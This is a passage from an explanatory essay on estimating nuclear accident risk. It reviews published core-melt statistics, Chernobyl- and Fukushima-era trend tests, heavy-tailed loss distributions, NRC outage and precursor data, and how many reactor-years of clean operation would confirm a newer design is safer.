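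No public body has published an authoritative record of nuclear accidents. Governments must tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above on the International Nuclear Event Scale, but the public can see each report for only 12 months. Lacking such a record, Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) had to reconstruct one from published literature for *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*. They warn that their results depend on a fuzzy definition of an accident.

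### A downward trend in core melts

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared four models to assess how much Fukushima should change the estimated rate of core melts. They left out minor events and used the ten core melts on Cochran's list, counting Fukushima as one.

The simplest model assumes a constant accident rate. A second does too, but combines the accident record with the NRC's 1990 risk assessments, which it treats as equivalent to one melt in 10,000 reactor-years of earlier experience. A third lets the rate change by a fixed percentage each year, and the last gives recent years more weight than earlier ones.

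| Model | Rate estimated to 2010 | Rate estimated to 2011 | Increase after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
| Constant rate, with risk assessments | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Steady trend | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 230% |
| Recent years count for more | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 4,320% |

The model with a steady trend gives strong evidence that core melts became rarer (p ≈ 0.00004). The rate fell by about 11% a year, halving every six years. On this trend, it dropped from one melt in 77 reactor-years in 1959 to one in 31,000 by 2011, a 400-fold improvement.

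The accident rate implied by the trend fitted to the record up to 2010 is hard to believe as a description of the present. At that rate, a world with 433 reactors would have a core melt about once in 240 years, yet the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. An exponential trend keeps falling at the same percentage rate, so a steep fall in the 1960s and 1970s makes the estimate for later decades extremely low.

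The last model gives older evidence less weight. Each year, the analyst multiplies all earlier melts and reactor-years by a factor ω, then adds the new year's figures. An ω of 1 would count every year equally. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated ω at 0.81, so a year's evidence loses half its weight in less than three and a half years and about 87% in ten. The world had gone 22 years without a core melt before Fukushima, so by 2010 the earlier accidents had almost no weight. Fukushima alone then raised the estimated melt rate to about its level in 1980, just after Three Mile Island and the second melt at Saint-Laurent. They concluded that Fukushima had offset decades of safety progress.

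The estimate depends far too much on how recent the last accident was. A rate of one core melt per 510 reactor-years would mean almost one a year among 433 reactors, and none has happened since 2011. If the fleet had stayed the same size, the same discounting would have cut the estimate by about 95% by 2026, to roughly one in 11,000. The actual risk is unlikely to have risen 44-fold in 2011 and then fallen more than 20-fold since.

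A better argument for giving recent years more weight is that accidents are neither identical nor independent, partly because each one changes safety standards, as Bizet and Lévêque (2016) point out in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*. But the low value of ω, which gives older years less weight, does not prove that accidents influence one another. The model had no separate time trend, so an accident rate that simply fell over the decades would also make older years look less relevant.

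The size of the Fukushima effect also varies between versions of the work. The abstract of the 2012 working paper reports a tenfold increase in risk, while its results table gives an increase of about 43 times the earlier rate. A slide presentation, *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2013), has the same table but describes the increase as 50 times. The journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), compares three definitions of an accident. Its abstract gives no figure, only the weaker but more reliable finding that the increase is greater than in the classic models.

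### How experimental reactors create the trend

Five of the ten core melts Cochran lists happened by the end of 1970, when the world had 685 reactor-years of experience. The other five happened over the next 14,000 or so reactor-years. But three of the early melts were at experimental or demonstration reactors: the Sodium Reactor Experiment, the army's SL-1 and Fermi 1.

The years up to 1970 account for 4.6% of all reactor-years accumulated by the end of 2011. If the rate of melts per reactor-year had never changed, each melt would have had a 4.6% chance of falling in that period. The last column gives the chance, under that assumption, that at least as many melts would have occurred by 1970 as actually did.

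| Melts counted | Up to 1970 | 1971 to 2011 | Chance if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten on Cochran's list | 5 | 5 | 0.004% |
| Without the three experimental and demonstration reactors | 2 | 5 | 4% |
| Rose and Sweeting's four | 1 | 3 | 17% |
| Melts of more than 1% of the core | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The evidence that the rate of core melts has fallen is overwhelming if all ten melts are counted, but borderline if three small and unusual reactors are excluded. Melts at large commercial reactors show no sign of a decline from the earliest years. The IAEA's count of reactor-years also leaves out two of the three unusual reactors, which further exaggerates the early rate.

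There is a case for including experimental plants in a record of commercial accidents, because engineers learned from early failures, although Wheatley and colleagues call their inclusion misleading. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* cites Jukka Laaksonen, a vice president of the Russian company Rusatom Overseas, who traced two basic safety principles to accidents of the 1950s. After fuel melted in the experimental reactor EBR-I, designers had to ensure that a rise in a reactor's power would weaken the chain reaction. The Windscale fire helped establish the use of several barriers against a radioactive release.

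Those lessons made later reactors safer than prototypes, but they came from a few experiments done before the industry had much commercial operating experience. They provide little evidence about whether the next thousand reactor-years at ordinary power plants will reduce the accident rate.

### The drop around Chernobyl

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette extended Sovacool's list to 174 events. To limit the effect of uneven reporting, they based their trend on the roughly 100 events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices. The cost included property damage, clean-up, lost output and other losses, plus $6 million for each death.

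From 1970 to 2014, the number of these events per reactor fell by about 4.9% a year. But a model with separate periods before and after Chernobyl fitted the data better than one smooth decline. In that model, the rate dropped from about 10 events per 1,000 reactor-years just before Chernobyl to about 4 just after. The rate also declined slightly within each period, but neither decline was statistically significant. The estimated rate for 2015 was 2 to 3 events per 1,000 reactor-years.

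A drop followed by a plateau looks more like a response to one disaster than like steady learning from operation. If so, running more reactors would not have produced it alone. However, owners needed years to install most safety changes, so many of those changes would have come too late to explain a sudden drop in 1986. There are only a few large events a year, too few to distinguish a sudden fall from one that took most of a decade.

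The estimated trend also depends on which accidents are listed. Hofert and Wüthrich used an older version of the list, with 61 losses above $20 million. They estimated a decline of 1.4% a year from 1970 to 2011, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been zero. They found no decline when they started from 1988. The longer list shows a decline of 4.9% a year from the same starting date, with almost the same cost threshold. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the added events, and a safety trend should not depend so heavily on them.

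The list also covers the whole nuclear industry, including fuel factories and waste stores, but the rate is the number of events per power reactor. Of the 15 costliest events on the list, seven happened at Sellafield in Britain, Rocky Flats in the United States and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which were weapons or reprocessing sites. All seven date from 1971 or earlier, so including them makes early power plants look worse than they were.

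### Fewer accidents, larger losses

Fewer accidents do not necessarily mean less total damage. The median cost of an event above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the two most expensive accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, both happened in the later period. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) expanded the list to 216 events and found that these two accounted for 84% of all damage. They concluded that nuclear accidents had become less frequent but more costly.

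The typical loss fell between the two periods (p = 0.015), although better reporting of small events after Three Mile Island could explain some of the fall. The evidence that extreme losses have become worse is weaker. In the 2015 analysis, 44 of the 103 losses came before 1980 and 59 after. The two largest both came in the later period, but this would happen about a third of the time even if the size of a loss were unrelated to its date.

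Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette also argue that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", events too extreme to belong to the same pattern as the smaller ones. They suggest that beyond some point an accident runs out of control and the damage multiplies. This is plausible, since a melted core can disable the equipment that workers need to contain it. But the statistical evidence rests on 15 radiation releases, four of which they treat as dragon kings. One of the four is Three Mile Island, which scores higher than Fukushima because their scale measures total radioactivity and doesn't account for how dangerous the released substances were. The evidence for dragon kings in financial losses is also weak, with p-values of around 0.1.

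### Losses with no finite average

Hofert and Wüthrich found that losses above $20 million roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds y is

P(loss > y) = (y / 20 million)^(−α)

A smaller tail exponent α means huge losses are more common. One study estimated α at 0.56 for all 61 losses and 0.78 for the 19 largest. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* gives 0.55 for events since 1980. When α is 1 or less, as in all three estimates, the distribution has no finite mean.

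With α = 0.56, losses of $2 billion to $4 billion are about 0.68 times as likely as losses of $1 billion to $2 billion but twice as large, so they add about 1.36 times as much to the average. Losses of $4 billion to $8 billion add 1.36 times as much again, and because this continues with each doubling, the total grows without limit. If α were above 1, each doubling would add less than the one before, and the average would be finite.

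An average calculated from real accidents is finite, but it mostly reflects the largest accident so far. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of the damage from the 174 events, so adding it raised the average loss per event by a factor of about 2.5. With α at 0.56, doubling the number of recorded events would typically raise the average by about 70%, because a longer record is more likely to contain a very large loss. A long quiet period has the opposite effect, making the industry look cheap to insure. Neither change shows that reactors have become more or less safe.

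No accident can cause infinite damage, so analysts have to assume a maximum. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated that if no accident could cost more than Fukushima, the average loss would be about $1.5 billion per event, and they expected about one event a year. The average would rise to $5.4 billion if the maximum were ten times higher, and to $20 billion if it were a hundred times higher. Nobody has data on accidents that large, so the average depends mainly on a guess about the maximum. Hofert and Wüthrich conclude that no insurer could offer unlimited cover for a finite premium.

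Preventing many moderate accidents may do little to reduce the total damage. An industry could learn steadily from small failures and still have most of its losses ahead of it. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, argue that reducing total risk requires making the most extreme accidents virtually impossible. Hofert and Wüthrich similarly recommend concentrating on limiting the consequences of accidents.

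### What counts as the cost of an accident

All these results depend on cost estimates, which have changed greatly. Hofert and Wüthrich used an early figure of $28 billion for Fukushima. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* put it at $166 billion. The 2018 database by Wheatley and colleagues gives a range of $244 billion to $415 billion.

The cost listed for Three Mile Island changed even more, from $2.8 billion in the older list to between $110 billion and $225 billion in the newer one. Almost all of the increase is the worldwide cost of safety improvements after the accident. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge a case for leaving this cost out, since the improvements were beneficial. Including it makes an accident look worse the more the industry learns from it.

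With the new figures, Fukushima accounts for about a third of all losses instead of 60%. The three major accidents together still account for about 80%, so damage is concentrated in a few events whichever database is used. The fitted value of α, however, might differ between databases.

Cost is also a poor measure of danger. In 2007, an earthquake shut down all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. The event was rated level 0 on the international scale, but repairs and lost output cost at least $12.6 billion. In 1999, a chain reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers and was rated level 4, but cost $200 million to $300 million. A trend in expensive events can therefore reflect electricity prices and regulators' decisions as well as safety.

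### Core melts before and after April 1986

Testing only core melts avoids the cost problem and reduces the reporting problem. The exact binomial test uses only the number of melts before and after a chosen date and the share of operating experience in each period. This example divides the record at the Chernobyl accident.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* counts 13,892 reactor-years from 1980 to 2014. Together with the world total and the growth of the fleet, this implies about 4,000 reactor-years up to the Chernobyl accident in 1986, or about 27% of the 14,766 accumulated by the end of 2011. Rose and Sweeting count three melts up to and including Chernobyl (the other two were at Chapelcross and Three Mile Island) and one after it, at Fukushima.

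If the rate never changed, each melt had a 27.1% chance of falling in the earlier period. The chance that at least three of the four did so is

P = 4 × 0.271³ × 0.729 + 0.271⁴ ≈ 0.058 + 0.005 = 0.063

The 0.058 is the chance of exactly three early melts, which can happen in four ways, and the 0.005 is the chance that all four were early. Together they give a p-value of 6.3%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The p-value would be between about 5% and 8% if the estimate of 4,000 reactor-years were wrong by 300 in either direction.

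By the end of 2026 the total should be about 20,900 reactor-years, of which the earlier period is only 19.1%. If there are no further melts, the same calculation gives 2.4%, so the result, which was borderline fifteen years earlier, becomes statistically significant.

If Fukushima counts as three melts, there are three melts before the date and three after, and the p-value rises to 20% in 2011 and 9% in 2026. The table repeats the test for other counts. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) has the widest count, listing eight melts before Fukushima at grid-connected reactors, including the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1.

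| Melts counted | Before and after, with Fukushima as one | As one, to 2011 | As one, to 2026 | As three, to 2011 | As three, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of the core | 2 and 1 | 18% | 10% | 41% | 25% |
| Rose and Sweeting | 3 and 1 | 6% | 2.4% | 20% | 9% |
| All commercial melts on Cochran's list | 5 and 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 7% | 1.6% |
| Lévêque, with Fukushima | 7 and 2 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.15% |

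Every way of counting suggests fewer melts per reactor-year after Chernobyl, but the strength of the evidence depends on small early melts. For large melts, which matter most to the public, even the most favourable version of the test gives 10%. It is better to count Fukushima once in this test, because its three melts were not independent.

These p-values are also too low, because the dividing date depends on the data. People choose April 1986 because a reactor exploded then, which guarantees at least one melt in the earlier period. Leaving Chernobyl out of Rose and Sweeting's count partly corrects for this. Two melts then remain before the date and one after, and the p-value rises to 18% in 2011 and 10% in 2026. Dividing the record at the end of 1970 instead gave 17% for all four melts.

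The size of any improvement is even less certain than its existence. Based on the four core melts Rose and Sweeting count, the rate fell from one per about 1,300 reactor-years through Chernobyl to one per 16,900 afterwards, roughly a thirteenfold improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from practically no improvement to more than 600-fold.

The result also depends on the stopping date. An analyst who ran this test at the end of 2010, ten weeks before the tsunami reached Fukushima, would have found three melts before Chernobyl and none after, with a p-value of about 2%. That would have looked like good evidence that the industry had learned to prevent core melts.

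## Unplanned shutdowns and near misses as evidence

Four core melts are too few to show whether reactors have become safer, so analysts also study smaller failures, which happen much more often. The typical error in a count of n independent events is about 1/√n of the count. That is 50% for four melts, 10% for 100 near misses, and less than 2% for 3,600 unplanned shutdowns. Analysts would notice a halving of the shutdown rate within a few years, but they could miss a halving of the melt rate for decades.

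Unplanned shutdowns and near misses are evidence about the risk of a core melt only if they share causes with core melts. Suppose that ordinary equipment faults cause all of a plant's unplanned shutdowns but only 40% of its core melt risk, and that floods and earthquakes cause the other 60%. If mechanics halve the number of faults, shutdowns also fall by half, but the risk of a core melt falls by only 20%.

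Reporting also has to stay constant, and changes in reporting were a weakness of Sovacool's accident list. Such changes are less likely to distort counts of shutdowns than counts of most small events, because a large plant is unlikely to stop supplying the grid unnoticed.

### Outages at 47 American plants

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, 1996) measured how the risk of an unplanned outage changed after Three Mile Island. The study followed all 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976 through the end of 1991. It divided each plant's history into operating spells, the periods between one outage and the next, for a total of 5,349 spells.

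More than 70% of the unplanned outages began with a scram. A scram at high power puts heavy mechanical and thermal loads on the plant, which can break other equipment while operators are dealing with the original fault. Each scram also relies on a shutdown system that has some chance of failing. If scrams become routine, operators may stop following emergency procedures carefully.

A simple count of outages per year can mislead, because a plant that spends more of the year closed has less time in which to fail. The risk also changes during a spell: it is high in the first days after a restart, then falls, and rises again late in a long run. David and colleagues therefore used a proportional hazards model:

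h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage t days after a restart, for a plant that is still running. The pattern h₀(t) is common to all plants, and α sets the level of risk for one plant in one period. The term βx adjusts for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage, and whether the plant was in its first year of operation. A run that ended in a planned outage counts as free of failure up to that day.

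The crude rates in the table follow from the average spell lengths and outage shares in the article.

| Period | Average spell | Unplanned outages per year of running | Adjusted risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 26 days | 10.2 | 1 |
| 1980–1985 | 33 days | 7.5 | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87) |
| 1986–1991 | 53 days | 4.2 | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.56) |

The adjusted risk roughly halved, and about 60% of the fall came between the second and third periods. The estimated risk fell at all but three plants, and the fall was statistically significant at 27. No plant had a significant increase.

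### Why the worst plants improved most

The plants that had been riskiest improved the most. Risk at Palisades in Michigan fell from 2.13 times the early average to 0.89 times, and at Brunswick 2 in North Carolina from 2.03 to 0.60. Of the 15 plants with the highest early risks, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

Risk fell more at the worst plants partly because the same percentage cut removes more risk from a bad plant. But the worst plants also improved more in percentage terms. Based on the article's figures for each plant, risk fell by about 60% at the nine worst plants still running after 1985, and by about a quarter at the seven best.

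David and colleagues think the reforms after 1979 are a plausible reason. The NRC and the industry's own inspectors had made fewer scrams an explicit goal, and would naturally have focused on the plants with the most. The NRC also kept several badly run plants closed for years in the late 1980s, which gave other owners a strong incentive to improve.

Luck could produce a similar pattern, because a plant with an unusually bad record in one period will tend to do better in the next. David and colleagues consider this explanation highly implausible, partly because the best plants did not get worse on average. But the average risk had halved, so a good plant whose risk stayed level had moved closer to the average. Three of the six best plants had higher estimated risks than before. Luck probably exaggerated the contrast between good and bad plants, but it cannot explain why the average fell by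 half.

David and colleagues also argue that the timing does not fit ordinary learning by doing, in which plants usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. These plants improved faster in their second decade. A rough calculation supports this argument. The average plant was about five years old in the middle of the first period, ten in the second and 16 in the third. If Wright's formula, with plant age as the measure of experience, described the whole decline, the risk in 1980–1985 would have been about 0.67. It was actually 0.80, and 0.67 is well outside the margin of error.

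However, the data do not prove that improvement suddenly accelerated. A steady fall of about 6% a year would have put the risk in the middle period at 0.74, just inside the margin of error. The three periods are too long to distinguish a steady decline from a delayed response to the reforms, and David and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much the reforms contributed.

Ownership seems to have mattered more than the reactor. David and colleagues found no significant difference in risk within 10 of 11 groups of reactors that shared a site and an owner. But Brunswick 2 and Cooper Station in Nebraska, two General Electric reactors of similar size and age with different owners, had early risks of 2.03 and 0.50. Different construction firms had designed and built the parts of most American plants outside the reactor, which may explain some of such gaps. If management explains the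 remainder, some owners already knew how to avoid outages in the 1970s, and others had yet to learn from them.

Owners also had a financial reason to learn. Together, the 27 plants that improved significantly lost 125 fewer days a year to unplanned outages, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. This fits Blandford and May's finding that companies more readily adopt lessons that make plants run better.

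### Shutdowns since 1991

The same data imply about 7.3 unplanned scrams per year of operation in the late 1970s and 2.6 in 1986–1991. Unplanned shutdowns have since become rarer. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) uses American data updated in 2015, which give 0.67 ordinary upsets a year for a pressurized-water reactor and 0.74 for a boiling-water reactor. Rarer events, such as a loss of outside power, bring the totals to about 0.8 and 0.9. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that reactors activate their safety systems less than once a year on average, excluding tests.

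Shutdowns appear to be about a third as frequent as in 1986–1991, though the comparison is rough because these sources define events differently. Shutdown counts have also become less useful for comparing plants, because a reactor that averages 0.8 shutdowns a year will have none in about 45% of years by chance. The NRC's overall ratings barely distinguish plants either. For 2025, the NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category.

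### How analysts score a near miss

A count of shutdowns gives a trivial fault the same weight as a dangerous one. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program instead estimates how close each event came to core damage. According to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee recommended in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, that analysts study real events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The agency set up the program after the accident.

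Plant owners must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. A contractor screens these reports and discards about 85% of them. For most of the rest, an analyst marks the equipment that really failed as failed in a risk model of the plant and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failure. The model then gives the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

If something has already upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the result is a conditional core damage probability. The invented plant in the earlier explanation of risk assessment had two diesel generators, which both fail on 0.14% of occasions, and a steam pump that fails one time in ten. If that plant loses outside power, the conditional probability is

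0.0014 × 0.1 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

If one diesel is already in pieces for repair, only the other diesel and the pump remain. The other diesel fails 2.1% of the time, counting the risk of contaminated fuel, so the probability is

0.021 × 0.1 = 2.1 × 10⁻³

A real event of this kind, at Catawba 2 in South Carolina in 1996, scored 2 × 10⁻³.

Staff may also find a fault before anyone needs the equipment. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose one of the invented plant's diesels was broken for three months without anyone knowing, and the plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year. The increase is

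0.25 × 0.05 × 0.1 × (0.021 − 0.0014) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

The NRC calls an event a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. An "important" precursor scores at least one in 10,000 and a "significant" one at least one in 1,000. By these definitions, the three-month diesel fault would be an ordinary precursor, and the loss of power during repairs would be a significant one.

For shutdowns and other upsets, the threshold can be higher than one in a million. The event must score at least as high as a permanent loss of the plant's main water supply or of its condenser, which turns used steam back into water. This excludes simple shutdowns in which all the safety equipment works, but it can also exclude events that look serious. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana cut off part of the plant's outside power. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold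 of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the NRC did not count it.

### The precursor record since 1969

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that the NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program's history. In 2024 the NRC received 165 reports from plant owners, analysed 24 events in detail and found nine precursors. It identified a tenth from an inspection finding.

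The number of precursors showed no significant trend over the decade (p = 0.6). Hunter takes this as a sign that owners are keeping the risk flat or falling and that current oversight works. But with only 74 events, even a drop of about a third, from 44 in the first five years to 30 in the last five, would have given a p-value of around 0.1. Of the nine groups of events Hunter tested, only precursors at boiling-water reactors showed a significant decline (p = 0.05), and one such result in nine tests could easily be due to chance.

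The NRC also publishes a yearly index that combines the scores of all precursors into an average risk per plant, counting long-lasting faults in every year they were present. The index has no significant trend either (p = 0.7), and it depends heavily on a few events. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the risk from all 74 precursors. Both scored below 0.001, so the scores for the whole decade add up to less than about 0.003. A single event as serious as the corrosion found at Davis-Besse in 2002, which scored 0.006, would have at least roughly tripled the total.

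The improvement is much clearer over the program's full history. The NRC lists every significant precursor since 1969 except Three Mile Island, which was more than a near miss. The sum of their scores is the number of core melts that analysts would have expected from these events.

| Period | Significant precursors | Expected core melts | Actual core melts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.00 | 1 |
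| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Since 2000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 |

The expected number of core melts fell by more than 95% between the 1970s and the 1980s. Two events contributed 0.7 of the 1.00 expected melts in the earlier period: the Browns Ferry fire of 1975 and a loss of instruments and cooling water at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. Without them, the total still fell about sevenfold. The only significant precursor since 2000 was at Davis-Besse. The NRC reported no "abnormal occurrences", a category that includes all significant precursors, at commercial reactors in fiscal year 2025.

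The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the NRC changed its methods. It used simplified calculations until 1992, which may have exaggerated the risk of some early events. But in its early screening, it usually discarded failures of safety equipment when a working back-up remained. Analysts later found that many of these failures exceed the threshold, so the NRC thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low. The NRC also began including earthquakes in its scores for faulty equipment in 2018 and high winds in 2020, which tends to raise recent scores. None of these changes seems large enough to explain the fall from 41 significant precursors to one.

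Owners may also have changed what they report. They filed 165 reports in 2024, compared with more than 6,600 in the three years from 1990 to 1992, although the two totals may not cover the same kinds of report. Fewer faults must explain some of that fall, but narrower reporting would also lower the count. Even when the rules stay the same, official reports omit some near misses. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), a study of reported events from 2021 to 2025, warns that such reports may under-represent moments of confusion that operators resolve before anything reportable happens.

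### More failures of diesel generators

Diesel generators are the main exception to the good recent record. In the three years to 2024, 16 precursors involved a failed diesel, matching the program's highest three-year total, from 1990 to 1992. Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade (p = 0.2). But six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved diesels or their supporting equipment. Two of those six came from a single fault at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, counted once for each of the plant's reactors.

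Less serious faults gave no warning of the rise in diesel precursors. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025) covered the 234 emergency diesels at 94 American reactors and counted 94 inspection findings of very low safety significance between March 2019 and May 2024, with no continuous upward trend. The rise in precursors may be chance, but if it is real, the minor faults were a poor guide to it.

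The Inspector General concluded that the NRC uses operating experience effectively when it inspects diesel generators. But the guidance for its operating-experience program was out of date, and the agency had not formally evaluated the program since 2012.

Diesel problems continued in 2025. Hope Creek in New Jersey dropped to the NRC's second performance category because its owner had not properly identified and corrected a leak of water into a diesel's lubricating oil, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

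### Whether small events foreshadow large ones

Three Mile Island shows the danger of judging safety by outages. Before the meltdown at Unit 2, its sister reactor, Unit 1, had the lowest risk of unplanned outages of all 47 plants, at a quarter of the average. Yet Unit 1's relief valve had the same flaw that contributed to the accident at Unit 2. The flaw did not show up in Unit 1's outage record because the valve had not been causing outages there.

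*Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) looked beyond a single plant and compared minor and serious events in six databases. It found a correlation, but a weaker and less consistent one than might be expected. A correlation would not prove that minor events lead to serious ones, since poor management could cause many small faults and separately raise the risk of a serious accident. Fewer small events are therefore some evidence of a lower accident risk, but the two need not fall by the same percentage.

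*The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes 1,250 safety-significant events from around the world. To trace causes directly, experts recorded where each event started, what failed and in what order, how severe the failures were, and what contributed to them. Researchers can use these records to examine whether minor and major events follow similar paths, which a simple count cannot show.

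The results so far suggest that the worst events differ in kind from the rest. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) finds that the severity of precursors follows a Pareto distribution, but that the largest events form a separate group, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette had argued from a much smaller set of radiation releases. Ayoub and Sornette also attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors (causes outside the system). They calculate that new designs that dealt with these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years of operation of the world fleet.

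If that 95% is roughly right, reducing pump and valve faults would do little to lower the total risk. Halving the risk from all internal causes would lower the total by only 2.5%. Yet natural phenomena, mostly hurricanes and high winds, caused only five of the 74 American precursors between 2015 and 2024. A record of mostly equipment faults can improve for years while the risk from a rare flood stays the same. The low sea defences at Fukushima had caused no damage before March 2011, so they would probably not have produced a precursor.

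### Checking the models with their own scores

Another weakness of near-miss scores is that analysts calculate them with the same kind of risk model the near misses are supposed to test. If a model omits a way for the safeguards to fail, the score omits it too. In the invented plant, an analyst who overlooked the diesels' shared fuel supply would put the chance of losing both at 0.0004 instead of 0.0014. A loss of outside power would then score 4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and would no longer count as an important precursor.

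The objection is serious because there are independent reasons to distrust the models. Sornette and colleagues found that the models greatly underestimated the losses from nuclear accidents. But the scores are only partly circular. As Ayoub and colleagues describe precursor analysis, the analyst observes the failures that happened and uses the model only for the remaining steps to core damage. A score therefore depends less on the model when the event came closer to that point.

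Real events can also expose a gap in a model. If contaminated fuel stopped both diesels, the analyst would have to add that possibility to the model before scoring the event. The NRC uses precursors in this way to improve its models, for example by adding common-cause failures and ways for operators to recover. This works only after the overlooked failure has happened somewhere and been reported.

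Ayoub and colleagues at ETH Zurich built two simplified models, one for each main type of water-cooled reactor. Each has about 250 basic failures or fewer, compared with tens of thousands in a typical industrial model. Using the same model for every plant of a type removes differences that come only from each owner's assumptions. The researchers also included failures that affect several systems at once because of bad procedures, design or safety culture, which most risk assessments leave out. They used their database to estimate how common these failures are.

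Ayoub and colleagues estimate the probability of such plant-wide failures at between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand, a hundredfold range, so the estimate is very uncertain even with 1,250 events. Their overall results agree well with published assessments of individual plants, but this agreement is only modest support for either, because they took their equipment failure figures from American reliability data that other assessments also use.

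The best test of the precursor scores is to compare them with what happened. The significant precursors since 1969 add up to about 1.06 expected core melts, and American commercial reactors had one in that time. This is reassuring about the general size of the scores, but it is a weak test. The chance of exactly one melt is 37% if the scores are right, 31% if they are twice as high as they should be, and 25% if they are half as high, so a single melt does little to distinguish between these possibilities. The test is also weak because analysts scored the events of the 1970s after the Three Mile Island accident, when they already knew how a core could melt.

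Individual scores are even harder to check. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 was the clearest warning of Three Mile Island, but it scored one in 1,000, the lowest score on the list of significant precursors. That score may be right, because the reactor was at low power and the crew closed a second valve in time. But an official who ranked the events of the 1970s by score would have put more than 30 of them ahead of Davis-Besse.

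## How much operation would prove a newer reactor safer

Near misses are only indirect evidence about core melts. The direct test of a new design is to run it and count the melts. The Poisson formula gives the number of reactor-years a design must run without a melt before its record is good evidence that it is safer.

### The rule of three

If a design has λ core melts per reactor-year, the chance of none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). A long clean record is therefore unlikely at a high rate. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, an analyst can set that chance to 5%:

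e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

λ ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After T reactor-years without a melt, they can exclude rates above 3/T with 95% confidence.

The IAEA's target for future plants is at most one core-damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years. Confirming it would take about 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) counts 417 operating reactors and 23 suspended ones at the end of 2024. If all 440 were of the new design and ran continuously, they would need about 680 years. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

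| Rate to confirm | Reactor-years without a melt | Years for 440 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,700 (the historical average to 2011) | 11,100 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the NRC's benchmark) | 30,000 | 68 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the IAEA's target) | 300,000 | 680 |
| 1 in 1.4 million (the EPR's calculated rate) | 4.2 million | 9,600 |

These are minimum times. A single melt would raise the requirement for the IAEA's target from 300,000 reactor-years to about 474,000. A design that only just met the target would be very likely to fail the test, since it would average three melts in 300,000 reactor-years. To have an 80% chance of no melts over that period, a design would need a true rate of about one melt per 1.3 million reactor-years.

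Politicians and engineers have often drawn strong conclusions from much shorter records. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years. Raju calculated what 394 reactor-years without a major accident could show, treating all accident rates as equally likely beforehand and ignoring other countries' experience. The probability that India's rate was below 1 in 3,700 reactor-years was only 10%. Raju found the same mistake in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which described some 200 reactor-years without a fuel melt as significant. At a rate of 1 in 3,700 reactor-years, there would be about a 95% chance of no fuel melt over that period.

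### The record of the newest reactors

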